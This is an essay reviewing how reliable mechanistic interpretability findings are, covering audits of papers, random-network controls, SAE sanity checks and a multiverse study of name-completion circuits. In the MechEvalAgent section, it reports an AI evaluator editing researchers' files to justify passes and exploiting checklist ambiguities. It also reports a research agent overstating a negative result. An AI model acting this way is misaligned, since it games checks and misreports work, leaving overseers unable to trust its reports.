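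Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper's example is a small version of the parallel circuits that Wang and colleagues described. Two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1, so either component alone reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. A researcher can test the circuits further by forcing A to 1 while the input is 0. The full system then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only a circuit with both components passes every test of this kind. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

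In the remaining failure, a researcher's claim doesn't match what they measured. For example, they may show that a simple classifier can read a concept from a network's activations, then claim that the network computes that concept. Applying the same method to a network with randomised weights exposes many such mistakes.

Publishing more null results would mostly help with misspecification. Two teams could still publish neat, accurate papers about A and B, and readers would learn that both accounts were incomplete only if someone compared them.

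### Existence and prevalence

As with the curve detectors, researchers can claim that a mechanism exists without counting how often they failed to explain other behaviours. But the number of candidate explanations they tried for the same behaviour does matter, because it affects how easily a wrong one could have passed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses.

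Measuring how often models can be interpreted requires counting both successful and failed attempts. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Many claims fall somewhere in between. A paper may describe a mechanism in one model and suggest that others work similarly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) observed that much of the field's work focused on a single small model, sometimes with the stated aim of generalising to large ones, and that nobody had systematically studied how well explanations carry over.

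### Easy tasks can produce the same literature

Even if researchers publish everything, 75% of published results can be clean. Suppose researchers choose 60 behaviours because they look tractable, explain 45 of them cleanly and publish all 60 results. Readers would see the same 45 clean results and 15 messy ones as in the first invented example.

Others share Sharkey and colleagues' view that researchers favour easy tasks. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the strongest results come from fairly well-scoped phenomena such as induction heads and name completion, and most detailed circuit analyses use small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. This misleads readers only if they assume the success rate on those problems applies to behaviours in general.

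The two kinds of selection need different remedies. If researchers withhold failures, publishing those failures would correct the bias. If they choose easy tasks, someone has to draw behaviours at random from a defined list and report how many have clean explanations. Both can happen at once, and they can be hard to tell apart. A researcher who looks at a behaviour for an afternoon, sees nothing promising and moves on could say she was choosing a task or abandoning an attempt.

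### The unknown quantities

For interpretability as a whole, every input to the formula is unknown. An audit could measure the share of published papers with clean explanations, but p depends on which behaviours count, what qualifies as an attempt, and how good the tools are.

The publication rates c and m are just as uncertain. *Reproducibility* (2025) asserts that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but gives no rate. Interpretability has no registry like the FDA's that could be used to calculate one. The rates also depend on what counts as publication, because m is presumably higher if forum posts are included.

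Even the division into clean and messy is a simplification. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that Ioannidis's model treats every hypothesis as either true or false. Circuits vary by degree, and moving the faithfulness threshold from 85% to 70% would change p without any change in the networks. Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's argument was partly circular because his model itself greatly reduced the value of evidence. The jump from 25% to 75% calls for similar caution because it follows from an assumed ninefold gap in publication rates.

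The share of messy cases that researchers present as clean may be the hardest number to find, because researchers may not realise they are doing it. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to forming hypotheses after seeing the results. They suggest that a similar survey of machine learning researchers would be easy to run. It would show how common these habits are, but not how many wrong explanations they produce.

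## Audits of interpretability papers and the changes to review they propose

Auditors can check published work directly, by reading papers closely or running their code, whereas surveys depend on researchers noticing and admitting their own habits. In 2026, two teams audited work in mechanistic interpretability, and a third designed a permanent system for such audits. Each team criticised a different part of the process and proposed a different change to review.

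### Causal claims and their assumptions

In the earlier invented example, a researcher holds 12 attention heads responsible for a model's choice of "are" over "is". Her measurements support this only if certain conditions hold, for instance that no other heads can do the same job and that switching off the rest of the model has not activated a mechanism that is normally idle. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions. When they claim that a policy caused an effect, they usually state their assumptions early on, so readers know what to challenge.

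In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for such statements in ten interpretability papers. They picked the papers by hand to cover circuit discovery, SAEs, probing (testing whether a concept can be read from a network's activations) and causal abstraction (matching a network's internals to a simple causal model). The ten include Wang and colleagues' paper on name completion and two well-known SAE papers from Anthropic. One person coded all ten and recorded reasons for each verdict so that others could dispute it.

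| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification assumptions, in their own section (yes) or discussed elsewhere (partly) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show the causal claim to be wrong | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A validation score used as causal support, with no separate statement of assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The validation scores in the last row are measures such as faithfulness. Lin and Liu mainly object that authors report a good score as if it settled the causal question. The two papers that clearly distinguished the score from the assumptions were both critiques of existing methods.

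Lin and Liu also give a case where an unstated assumption failed. Researchers who explain a model with SAE features usually assume that the SAE has found the model's own units. Researchers later trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Which features an SAE finds therefore depends partly on the size the researcher chooses for it.

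As the table's first row shows, none of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions. But such sections are a convention from economics that nobody had asked interpretability researchers to adopt, and six of the papers did discuss their assumptions to some extent. The lack of tests is more worrying, because a causal claim that nobody has tried to disprove deserves less trust whatever the field's conventions. Lin and Liu say that ten hand-picked papers can't show how common these problems are, and that their argument doesn't depend on the counts.

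### Errors in the descriptions of the audited papers

Lin and Liu describe some of the papers incorrectly. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit has 26, as *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports. They also write that Bricken and colleagues, in one of the two Anthropic papers, attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but that team studied a one-layer model it had trained itself.

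Lin and Liu make a more serious error when they say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the worry that a second pathway might do the same job. Wang and colleagues raise it themselves with their toy case of parallel circuits, and a circuit that leaves out a working duplicate would fail their completeness test. It is hard to see why the coder recorded the paper as having no test that could prove its claim wrong.

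Lin and Liu are also inconsistent about a paper by Makelov and colleagues on misleading results from patching. They praise it for showing that a patched direction may not be what drives the behaviour, but elsewhere they say Makelov and colleagues assumed that the patched part was the sole driver.

These errors hardly affect the finding about dedicated sections, because checking whether a paper has one takes little judgement. They matter for the other two rows, where a single reader judged each case and another might have given Wang and colleagues at least a "partly".

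### Thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of work. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions. Abstracts have no sections, so the coders could not have found one even if the full paper included it. The extension can only show what authors mention in their abstracts. Lin and Liu defend using abstracts because readers and reviewers see them first.

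Nineteen of the 30 papers used validation scores as causal support if disagreements between the coders were resolved in the paper's favour, and 26 did if they were resolved against it. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu think this disagreement supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to code. But vague coding rules, or abstracts too short to judge, would have produced the same disagreement.

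Abstracts about activation patching did best. By the stricter count, two of seven relied on a validation score, compared with all six on SAEs and all three on causal abstraction. Lin and Liu attribute this to published warnings about patching. If they are right, critiques change how researchers write, but so few papers are weak evidence, and some of the seven may be critiques themselves.

In a 2023 review, Nauta and colleagues examined more than 300 major AI conference papers that introduced a method for explaining AI systems. One in three supported the method only with examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested it with users. Most of these papers predate research on circuits in language models, so the figures don't apply directly to that work. They do show that Casper's complaint about hand-picked examples was well founded for the wider field of explainable AI.

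### A disclosure rule for causal claims

Lin and Liu want conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens when it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
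5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Their suggested list for activation patching has three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, patching does not activate dormant parallel pathways, and the score measures the behaviour of interest. In the invented example, the researcher would have to state that no heads outside her 12 can perform the task. She could check this by removing the 12 from the full model, but under current norms she could publish her faithfulness score without doing so.

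However, she could also comply without running it, because the fourth requirement lets her just write a sentence about what would count against the assumption. Lin and Liu foresee that authors may fill the section with boilerplate. They propose giving reviewers guidance on telling boilerplate from substantive answers, but reviewers with little time may not manage to do so.

Lin and Liu respond to two objections to their rule. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the rule covers only papers that use causal language. This reply is consistent, but it allows researchers to escape the rule by rewording the abstract, and readers may still take a "circuit" to be a cause. The second objection is that the field is too young for formal rules. Lin and Liu reply that they are not imposing any particular theory of causation, only asking authors to write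 down what their experiments already assume.

The rule might also strengthen the selection for clean results. If reviewers mark a paper down whenever an assumption fails, authors with messy results will find them harder to publish and have more reason to set them aside. The rule would work better if reviewers rewarded honest reports of failed assumptions, but Lin and Liu's audit provides no evidence on whether they would.

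### Running the code behind 30 projects

Reviewers often lack the time or computing power to run a paper's code, so they mostly judge the write-up. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads the write-up and runs the code. They tested it on 30 projects. Humans wrote ten of these, including well-known work on locating and editing facts inside GPT models. An AI research agent produced the other 20. Ten of those repeated known studies, such as the one on name completion, and the rest investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

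MechEvalAgent uses a checklist of pass-or-fail items. For coherence, it checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, and the main results come with error bars or statistical tests. For reproducibility, it checks whether the code runs and correctly does what the write-up describes. A fresh AI session then repeats the experiments without seeing the report, and another agent checks whether the new results fall within 5% of the old ones. For generalisability, MechEvalAgent tests whether the finding holds for a new example and a new model.

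More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These percentages are less alarming given what counts as a failure. The reproducibility part has ten or eleven items, and Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times, counting an item as failed if the project failed it in any run. A project therefore had about 30 chances to fail. A project fails one of the items if any block of code needlessly repeats another, so a clumsy but correct notebook could count as a reproducibility failure. Human judges agreed with the system on that item only 30% to 40% of the time.

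Many of the other failures came from missing software packages or mismatched array sizes. In the AI-written projects, such errors often appeared early, and the research agent fixed them in the next block of code. They make a project harder to rerun, but they don't suggest that its conclusion is too tidy.

### The human-written projects

The ten human-written projects passed 78.9% of the checks on average, compared with about 75% for the AI-written ones. Bai and colleagues don't split the two headline percentages by human and AI work, but readers can work out most of the split from other figures in the paper.

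All 20 AI-written projects and four of the ten human-written ones failed the coherence item on error bars and statistical tests. These 24 projects make up the full 80% that failed on coherence, so the coherence failure rate for human-written projects was apparently 40%, and all four that failed lacked a proper measure of uncertainty. More than 90% of the 30 projects had some reproducibility failure. At most two projects therefore had none, so at least eight of the ten human-written projects had one or more.

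Bai and colleagues describe two of these cases. In a project on erasing concepts from a language model, the paper reported probing experiments and tests against attacks, but the released files did not include the code for either, so an outsider can't check the robustness results without rewriting the experiment. In a project on how models track characters' beliefs, one notebook would not open because of a formatting error, which is probably an oversight that someone could repair in minutes.

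All the generalisability failures were also in human-written work. The paper attributes this partly to demonstration code tied to one type of model, so these failures are weak evidence that the findings themselves don't generalise.

The AI-written projects contain the clearest examples of conclusions that are neater than the evidence justifies. When the research agent repeated the name-completion study, the circuit it found kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, meaning that on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent still reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating the published conclusion from its training data. In another project, the agent claimed to have found an important circuit for handling unanswerable questions, although removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing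 random components. Neither case shows how human researchers behave, but if Bai and colleagues are right about the training data, papers with neat conclusions could shape later AI-written research even when new data contradict them.

### Can an AI system judge the work?

Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges, with one judge for each project. They used the same checklist as MechEvalAgent and found 87 problems. The system caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. The judges rated its reports above 4.7 out of 5 on average. No independent expert took part, and people who build an evaluation system are likely to interpret its checklist much as the system does. The count of 51 extra problems is also uncertain, because averages in the paper's appendix imply about 137.

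Bai and colleagues then removed the system's ability to run code, and in one version let it see only the written report. Agreement with the judges fell from above 80% to about 45%. They conclude that reviewers need to run experiments, not just read about them. However, the version that saw only the report failed projects too often, whereas it should have been too generous if a good story fools reviewers. An AI system's mistakes are a poor guide to those of human reviewers, so the comparison is not evidence for or against the claim that reviewers reward clean explanations.

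With full access, the system was instead too lenient. It tended to avoid negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass projects. In early runs it sometimes edited the researchers' files to justify a pass, until the team restricted its access. A conference that adopted such a tool would have to guard against this new source of leniency.

Under the proposed remedy, authors would submit their plan, data and code with the paper. AI agents would check that the code runs and the numbers match, and human reviewers would judge novelty, framing and importance. The agents took about an hour for each human-written project, while a human judge took more than three, so the checks look practical. They would catch a conclusion that contradicts the project's data, like the one in the name-completion project.

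Comparing the plan with the code could also reveal when a researcher dropped the intended method for one that gave a nicer result, but only if the plan was written before the results were known, as in preregistration. Human-written projects rarely came with such a plan, so Bai and colleagues took it from the finished paper. If researchers had already rewritten their account of the method to fit the results, the plan and the code would match despite the change.

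### Reviewing papers after publication

The broadest proposal comes from Lan and colleagues, who argued at ACL in July 2026 that review should continue after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of how small networks compute group operations. Lan and colleagues did not code or rerun any papers.

They propose a website where researchers post work that doesn't fit into a paper, including null results, replications, criticisms of a single plot and unfinished experiments. Each entry would link to code and data so that others could continue the work. As an example of what gets lost, they cite a LessWrong comment by a researcher who retested the name-completion circuit with a stricter method and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, but someone who read only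 the original paper would not learn that there was any question about the result.

The site would also host draft guidelines. Someone might propose that every circuit paper include a random-network control, which means also applying the paper's method to a network with randomised weights. Others would post evidence for or against the rule, and outside auditors could consult the debate. Another suggested guideline, meant to reduce cherry-picking, is that researchers test on random or complete sets of data and report the negative cases. A separate tool would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn everyone following the claim if an assumption turned out to be false.

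Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented medical study, in which researchers claim to have found the components that a model uses to mark descriptions of possible heart attacks as "urgent". The auditors reproduce the main plots but notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have no effect. A patch that raises both logits equally can produce this result, because it takes probability from all the other words. "Urgent" becomes more probable, but the model is no closer to choosing it over "non urgent". Rerunning the original code would not have exposed the mistake, because the code worked as intended.

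### Objections to common standards

Lan and colleagues answer five objections. One is that an explanation needs no audit if it works in practice, for example if researchers can use it to steer a model. They reply that people still have to define what steering "well" means, and that a benchmark may not resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Another objection is that standards would discourage creative work. Lan and colleagues want only minimal rules, each backed by evidence and open to removal, and they warn that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is.

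Lan and colleagues would ask for basic checks rather than exact thresholds for every experiment, and would treat a claim as more uncertain when its authors could not carry out those checks. This approach responds to critics who may think good practice is too hard to define. They respond to the complaint that standards are premature by arguing that early drafts would show where researchers disagree, and that a larger and more varied field would be harder to organise later.

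The last objection is that techniques change too fast. They answer that general approaches such as activation patching, steering and circuit discovery will last. This is plausible for those three, but detailed advice could quickly become outdated. According to Potts, great enthusiasm for SAEs gave way to widespread doubt in under a year.

The bigger difficulty is getting people to take part, and Lan and colleagues admit that the platform has no users yet. They hope to attract them with public profiles that credit each review, replication and null result, much as programmers show employers their record on GitHub. Researchers already post critiques on LessWrong for little formal reward, which suggests some would use the new site. But a list of null results only helps a career if employers and supervisors value it, which the platform can't ensure. Of the three proposals, only this one provides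 a place to publish failed circuit searches.

### Second Look Research

Second Look Research, a small group at the University of Chicago, has already begun repeating published experiments. It grew out of a forum discussion in *zroe1's Shortform*, where zroe1 invited others to help replicate AI safety papers. One commenter objected that the post treated failed replications as common without naming any. According to *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab*, the group's fellowship was one of two programmes at the university's Existential Risk Laboratory in summer 2026.

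One of the fellowship's replications tested *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), in which Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit superposition to fool a network with tiny changes to its input. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The fellows reproduced all three core claims for a toy classifier: attacks exploited the overlap, models without superposition were more robust, and correlations in the data gave different models similar internal layouts, which allowed an attack on one to work on another.

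Another replication, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, followed up a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. Lindsey told models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept, and found that the concept appeared more strongly in their activations when they were told to think about it. The fellows found the same pattern in Qwen3 models, which suggests that it is not unique to Anthropic's Claude.

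*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post from outside Second Look, tested a different part of Lindsey's study, in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. It reports no case that met Lindsey's strict definition, even after a search over layers and strengths. The null result may reflect a difference between Llama and Claude, since Lindsey had described the ability as highly unreliable even in the models that showed it best. In this case it was still published, though not in a journal.

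Two successful replications are encouraging, but they are too few to show much about the field as a whole. In the social and behavioural sciences, one project retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers and reproduced about half. Nobody has a comparable figure for interpretability, and producing one would be slow. Second Look's fellows ran into incomplete code and settings that differed from the published ones, and writing up the results could take longer than the engineering. Replications also seldom lead to full publications. The Echo Prize tries to make up for this by paying people, starting with students, to replicate AI safety results.

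### Attempts that leave no paper

Auditors can only examine what researchers release. If a team dropped four behaviours before explaining a fifth and reported only the fifth, Lin and Liu's coders, MechEvalAgent and Second Look's fellows would all miss the other four, even if the paper listed every assumption, came with working code and replicated.

None of these teams compared accepted papers with rejected ones, so they also can't tell whether reviewers preferred tidier work. Lan and colleagues' platform would reveal only the missing attempts that researchers chose to post.

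The evaluator had a more complete record of Bai and colleagues' AI-written projects, which included the research agent's prompts, plans and logs. If a laboratory kept such records for every project, including abandoned ones, auditors could count how many searches ended without a clean explanation.

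## Experiments on how easily a clean explanation can be produced

Researchers can measure how easily the standard methods produce a tidy explanation, even though auditors can't detect an abandoned circuit search from a finished paper. They can run a method on a network that has learned nothing, where any account of learned behaviour must be wrong. They can also analyse the same trained network in many defensible ways and check whether the explanations agree.

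### Reading sentiment from an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration on a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and tested whether the main patterns of variation at each layer correlated with the reviewer's verdict, positive or negative. Although the network was untrained, some correlations were statistically significant, and a simple probe trained on the activations predicted the verdict better than chance.

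The correlations are weak. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to survive such a correction.

The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because the information it used was really there. A BERT with random weights still turns each word into its own consistent set of numbers, so a sentence's average activations contain some information about its words, and a word like "awful" predicts a bad review. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

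To guard against that mistake, the paper's test applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, p can fall as low as 1/21 (about 0.048), so a basic version of the test takes little compute.

The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random copies for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers outperformed the random copies.

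The third task tested a well-known claim that language models learn a map of the world. The probe predicted the coordinates of places from activations in Pythia-160m, an open language model. This time the random copies kept the trained word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word on entry to the network). Those embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end of the network. The results support a weaker form of the claim, since most of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

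A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. For parts of speech, according to the paper, much of the information comes from the words themselves and passes through random layers intact. Unlike the usual comparison with guessing, the control separates what training added from what the input already contained.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a random-network control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on ordinary trained models, on the same models before training, and on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In a noise version, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so the same word had a different input each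 time it appeared.

They scored the features with a common automated procedure, in which a separate language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The model is then given passages with certain words marked and judges from the description whether those words activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the noise version fell to near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively poorly, so they were easier to tell apart from the trained ones.

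Many SAE features respond to a single word or word fragment, which probably explains the overlap. A feature that is active only on "the" is easy to describe and recognise, and a random network can produce many such features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers hold more abstract features, but stayed low in random models. The SAE features therefore differed between trained and random models, but the average score didn't reflect the difference.

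Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture real learned features in trained models, but they object to treating a high average score as proof. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter who had read replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers considers the results valid but thinks the scoring procedure partly explains them. This is compatible with Heap and colleagues' claim, because authors use the same kind of procedure to argue that their features are interpretable.

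Two facts are evidence against concealment. Bricken and colleagues, who wrote one of the first well-known SAE papers at Anthropic, had run a random-network control. Their scores distinguished the trained network from the random one, but they tested a one-layer model, and the gap narrows in larger models. The criticism also passed peer review when ICLR accepted *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* as a poster for 2026.

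### Randomising the autoencoder instead of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder stores the direction that each feature contributes to the activations. In one version they fixed the encoder at random values and trained the rest, and in another they did the same with the decoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only within a limited angle of its random starting point.

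The fully trained SAEs scored only slightly higher on interpretability (0.90 against 0.87) and on a test of whether single features match known concepts (0.72 against 0.69). They scored marginally lower on a test of editing facts by changing features (0.72 against 0.73). If these standard scores measure how well an SAE has learned a model's features, the fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher.

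The soft-frozen version was only partly random, however. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 a right angle. Under that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature that was at right angles to it at the start. That is a lot of learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle. The versions with a fixed encoder or decoder also learned their remaining parameters. The comparison shows that the scores are insensitive to large restrictions on learning, which is a problem in itself, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

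Their test on artificial data is more direct, because they knew which features the SAEs should find. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features each. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. A researcher who reported only the 71% would be accurate but would leave out that the SAEs had missed most of the true features.

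### One task, 15,840 analyses

Experiments on random networks show that a method can return an explanation where none is warranted. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how many conflicting explanations the standard tools return for a network that does perform the task. The study is a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible combination of analytic choices and reports the spread of results. The single-author preprint, dated 12 August 2026, covers only the name-completion task in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had studied.

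Mahale's motive was regulatory. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how they work, and circuits are an obvious candidate for that documentation. But a filing is worth little if a second competent analyst, with the same model and the same software, would file something incompatible. Mahale therefore took seven choices that such an analyst has to make, with every option drawn from a published implementation:

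| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score each connection's importance | 7 |
| What to substitute for removed activations | 7 |
| Which altered prompts supply the substitutes (relevant to five of the seven substitutions) | 4 |
| Which metric to judge the circuit by | 4 |
| How strict a threshold to set for the circuit's size | 3 |
| Which version of the prompts to use | 2 |
| Which random sample of prompts to draw | 5 |

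These make 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time because of a fault in the software library, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 produced a circuit.

A fixed computer program then turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread, such as "early layers, distributed". If n_c circuits lead to claim c, and there are N circuits in total, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

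F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

F was 73.2%, and its maximum with nine possible claims is about 89%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the circuits. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5% and contradicts the first.

Requiring every analyst to use the same metric would only lower the rate to 59.4%, and standardising any other single choice would help less. Changing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference, so the disagreement comes mainly from decisions analysts make deliberately.

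### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits contained between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges (connections between two components). Two analysts who agree about the mechanism but draw the circuit's boundary in different places would count as disagreeing. Mahale checked for this by removing size from the claim and comparing only circuits with the same number of edges. The claims still differed in 27.1% of pairs.

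The lower figure, 27.1%, is the fairer one to quote, but it understates the disagreement among circuits small enough to work as an explanation. More than a third of the circuits have 5,000 edges or more, and at those sizes every circuit gave the same claim. At each smaller size, claims differed in 34% to 58% of pairs.

Differences in size also help explain the study's most striking result, that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the edges found in either circuit. Mahale's counts by size imply that in 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. Such a pair can't share more than 4% of its combined edges, even if the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. Much of the low overlap would therefore have occurred even if the analysts had agreed on which edges mattered most.

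### The locked plan and the prediction that failed

Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the predictions, thresholds and analysis before running the main experiment. The plan, a timestamped entry in the project's public code repository, included the program that turns circuits into claims, so Mahale couldn't adjust their wording afterwards to produce more disagreement. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome, and logged every departure from the plan, noting whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result.

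Before locking the plan, Mahale ran a small trial slice, which showed that the threshold rule would discard far more circuits under some metrics than others. Mahale disclosed this before the lock but kept the rule, so one metric accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the intended 25%. The thresholds date from 6 August, six days before the paper, and the repository is the project's own rather than an independent registry. The plan still clearly constrained the write-up, because Mahale reported that one of its predictions had failed.

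Mahale had predicted that claims from discovered circuits would be about as unstable as claims from random circuits of the same sizes. Surprisingly, claims from the discovered circuits were measurably less stable, differing in 73.2% of pairs compared with 67.7% for the random ones. Taken at face value, the discovery software did worse than choosing edges at random.

The breakdown by size shows why that reading is wrong:

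| Edges in the circuit | Discovered circuits: pairs with different claims | Random circuits: pairs with different claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

This analysis divides GPT-2 small into 156 components. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all of them, so every such circuit leads to the same claim, which is too vague to identify anything specific about the model. When Mahale averaged over pairs of equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable, and their claims differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

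The discovered circuits also overlap more than random ones. Mahale puts their average overlap at 45 times chance, but the baseline for that figure is the chance overlap of two 200-edge circuits, and very large circuits overlap a good deal by chance. A rough calculation from the counts of circuits by size gives about six times chance. The discovery methods pick up real structure in the network, but an analyst can still describe that structure in many ways.

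Mahale has preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper came out. Until someone runs it, the percentages apply only to GPT-2 small on this task.

### Do different circuits carry out different computations?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* appeared two months before Mahale's preprint and gives a more reassuring account of the same instability. The researchers used a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They searched for circuits separately with rare, medium-frequency and common words, and repeated each search three times with new words.

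Repeating the search was enough to change the circuit. In the largest of the five Pythia models, two searches with equally common words shared on average only 39% of their combined edges. But the differences hardly affected performance. Edges found for only one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups almost as much as on the group they came from. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges common to most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect a real difference in mechanism. When the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, the tests correctly found two mechanisms.

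If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in the same way, the conflicting claims would be different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale tested this objection with the other paper's measures. The two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, barely above chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated.

The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because they use "the same function" in different senses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly tests whether a circuit found on one set of words still works on another, while kappa measures whether two circuits make the same mistakes. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time, with their errors on unrelated prompts, would pass the first test and score zero on the second.

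The circuits also differ in quality. A third of Mahale's have only 10 edges, and accuracy across the range of sizes runs from 51% to 95%. A circuit at 51% does about as well as guessing between the two names, so its successes can't be expected to match another circuit's. Almost all the circuits in the copying study recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. That study also used a slower search method because the best-known quick one, which ranks edges by an estimate of their importance, recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy at the same circuit size in the larger models. Mahale's grid relies on the quick family of methods. Every option in the grid came from published software, but a stricter standard for which options are defensible might remove much of the disagreement.

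Both studies suggest that authors can fairly safely say that a model copies by finding the earlier occurrence of a pattern, because the attention heads known for doing this appeared in the circuits for nearly every group of words. Authors take a much greater risk if they say that 200 particular edges, or the late layers, are responsible.

Researchers have so far shown interchangeability only on narrow tasks in fairly small models. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations in tiny networks, both when they first located a circuit and then interpreted it and when they first proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in the network. Many incompatible candidates remained even when they required the circuit to be faithful and as small as possible, and random networks also yielded explanations. The explanations disagreed about the algorithm itself.

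### When the score prefers the worse circuit

An analyst choosing among candidate circuits would normally keep the one with the highest faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether that rule works. They took circuits from earlier studies, including the name-completion circuit, and made many alternatives of equal size by randomly swapping some of their parts for others. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, then measured how well its answers reproduced the full model's behaviour on new prompts. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

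When the removed activations were replaced with ones from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 4% and 8% of pairs of altered circuits, depending on which of four language-model tasks was used. When they were replaced with zeros, it misranked between 19% and 53%. On a task about comparing years, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher in a misranked pair was less accurate than the other by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

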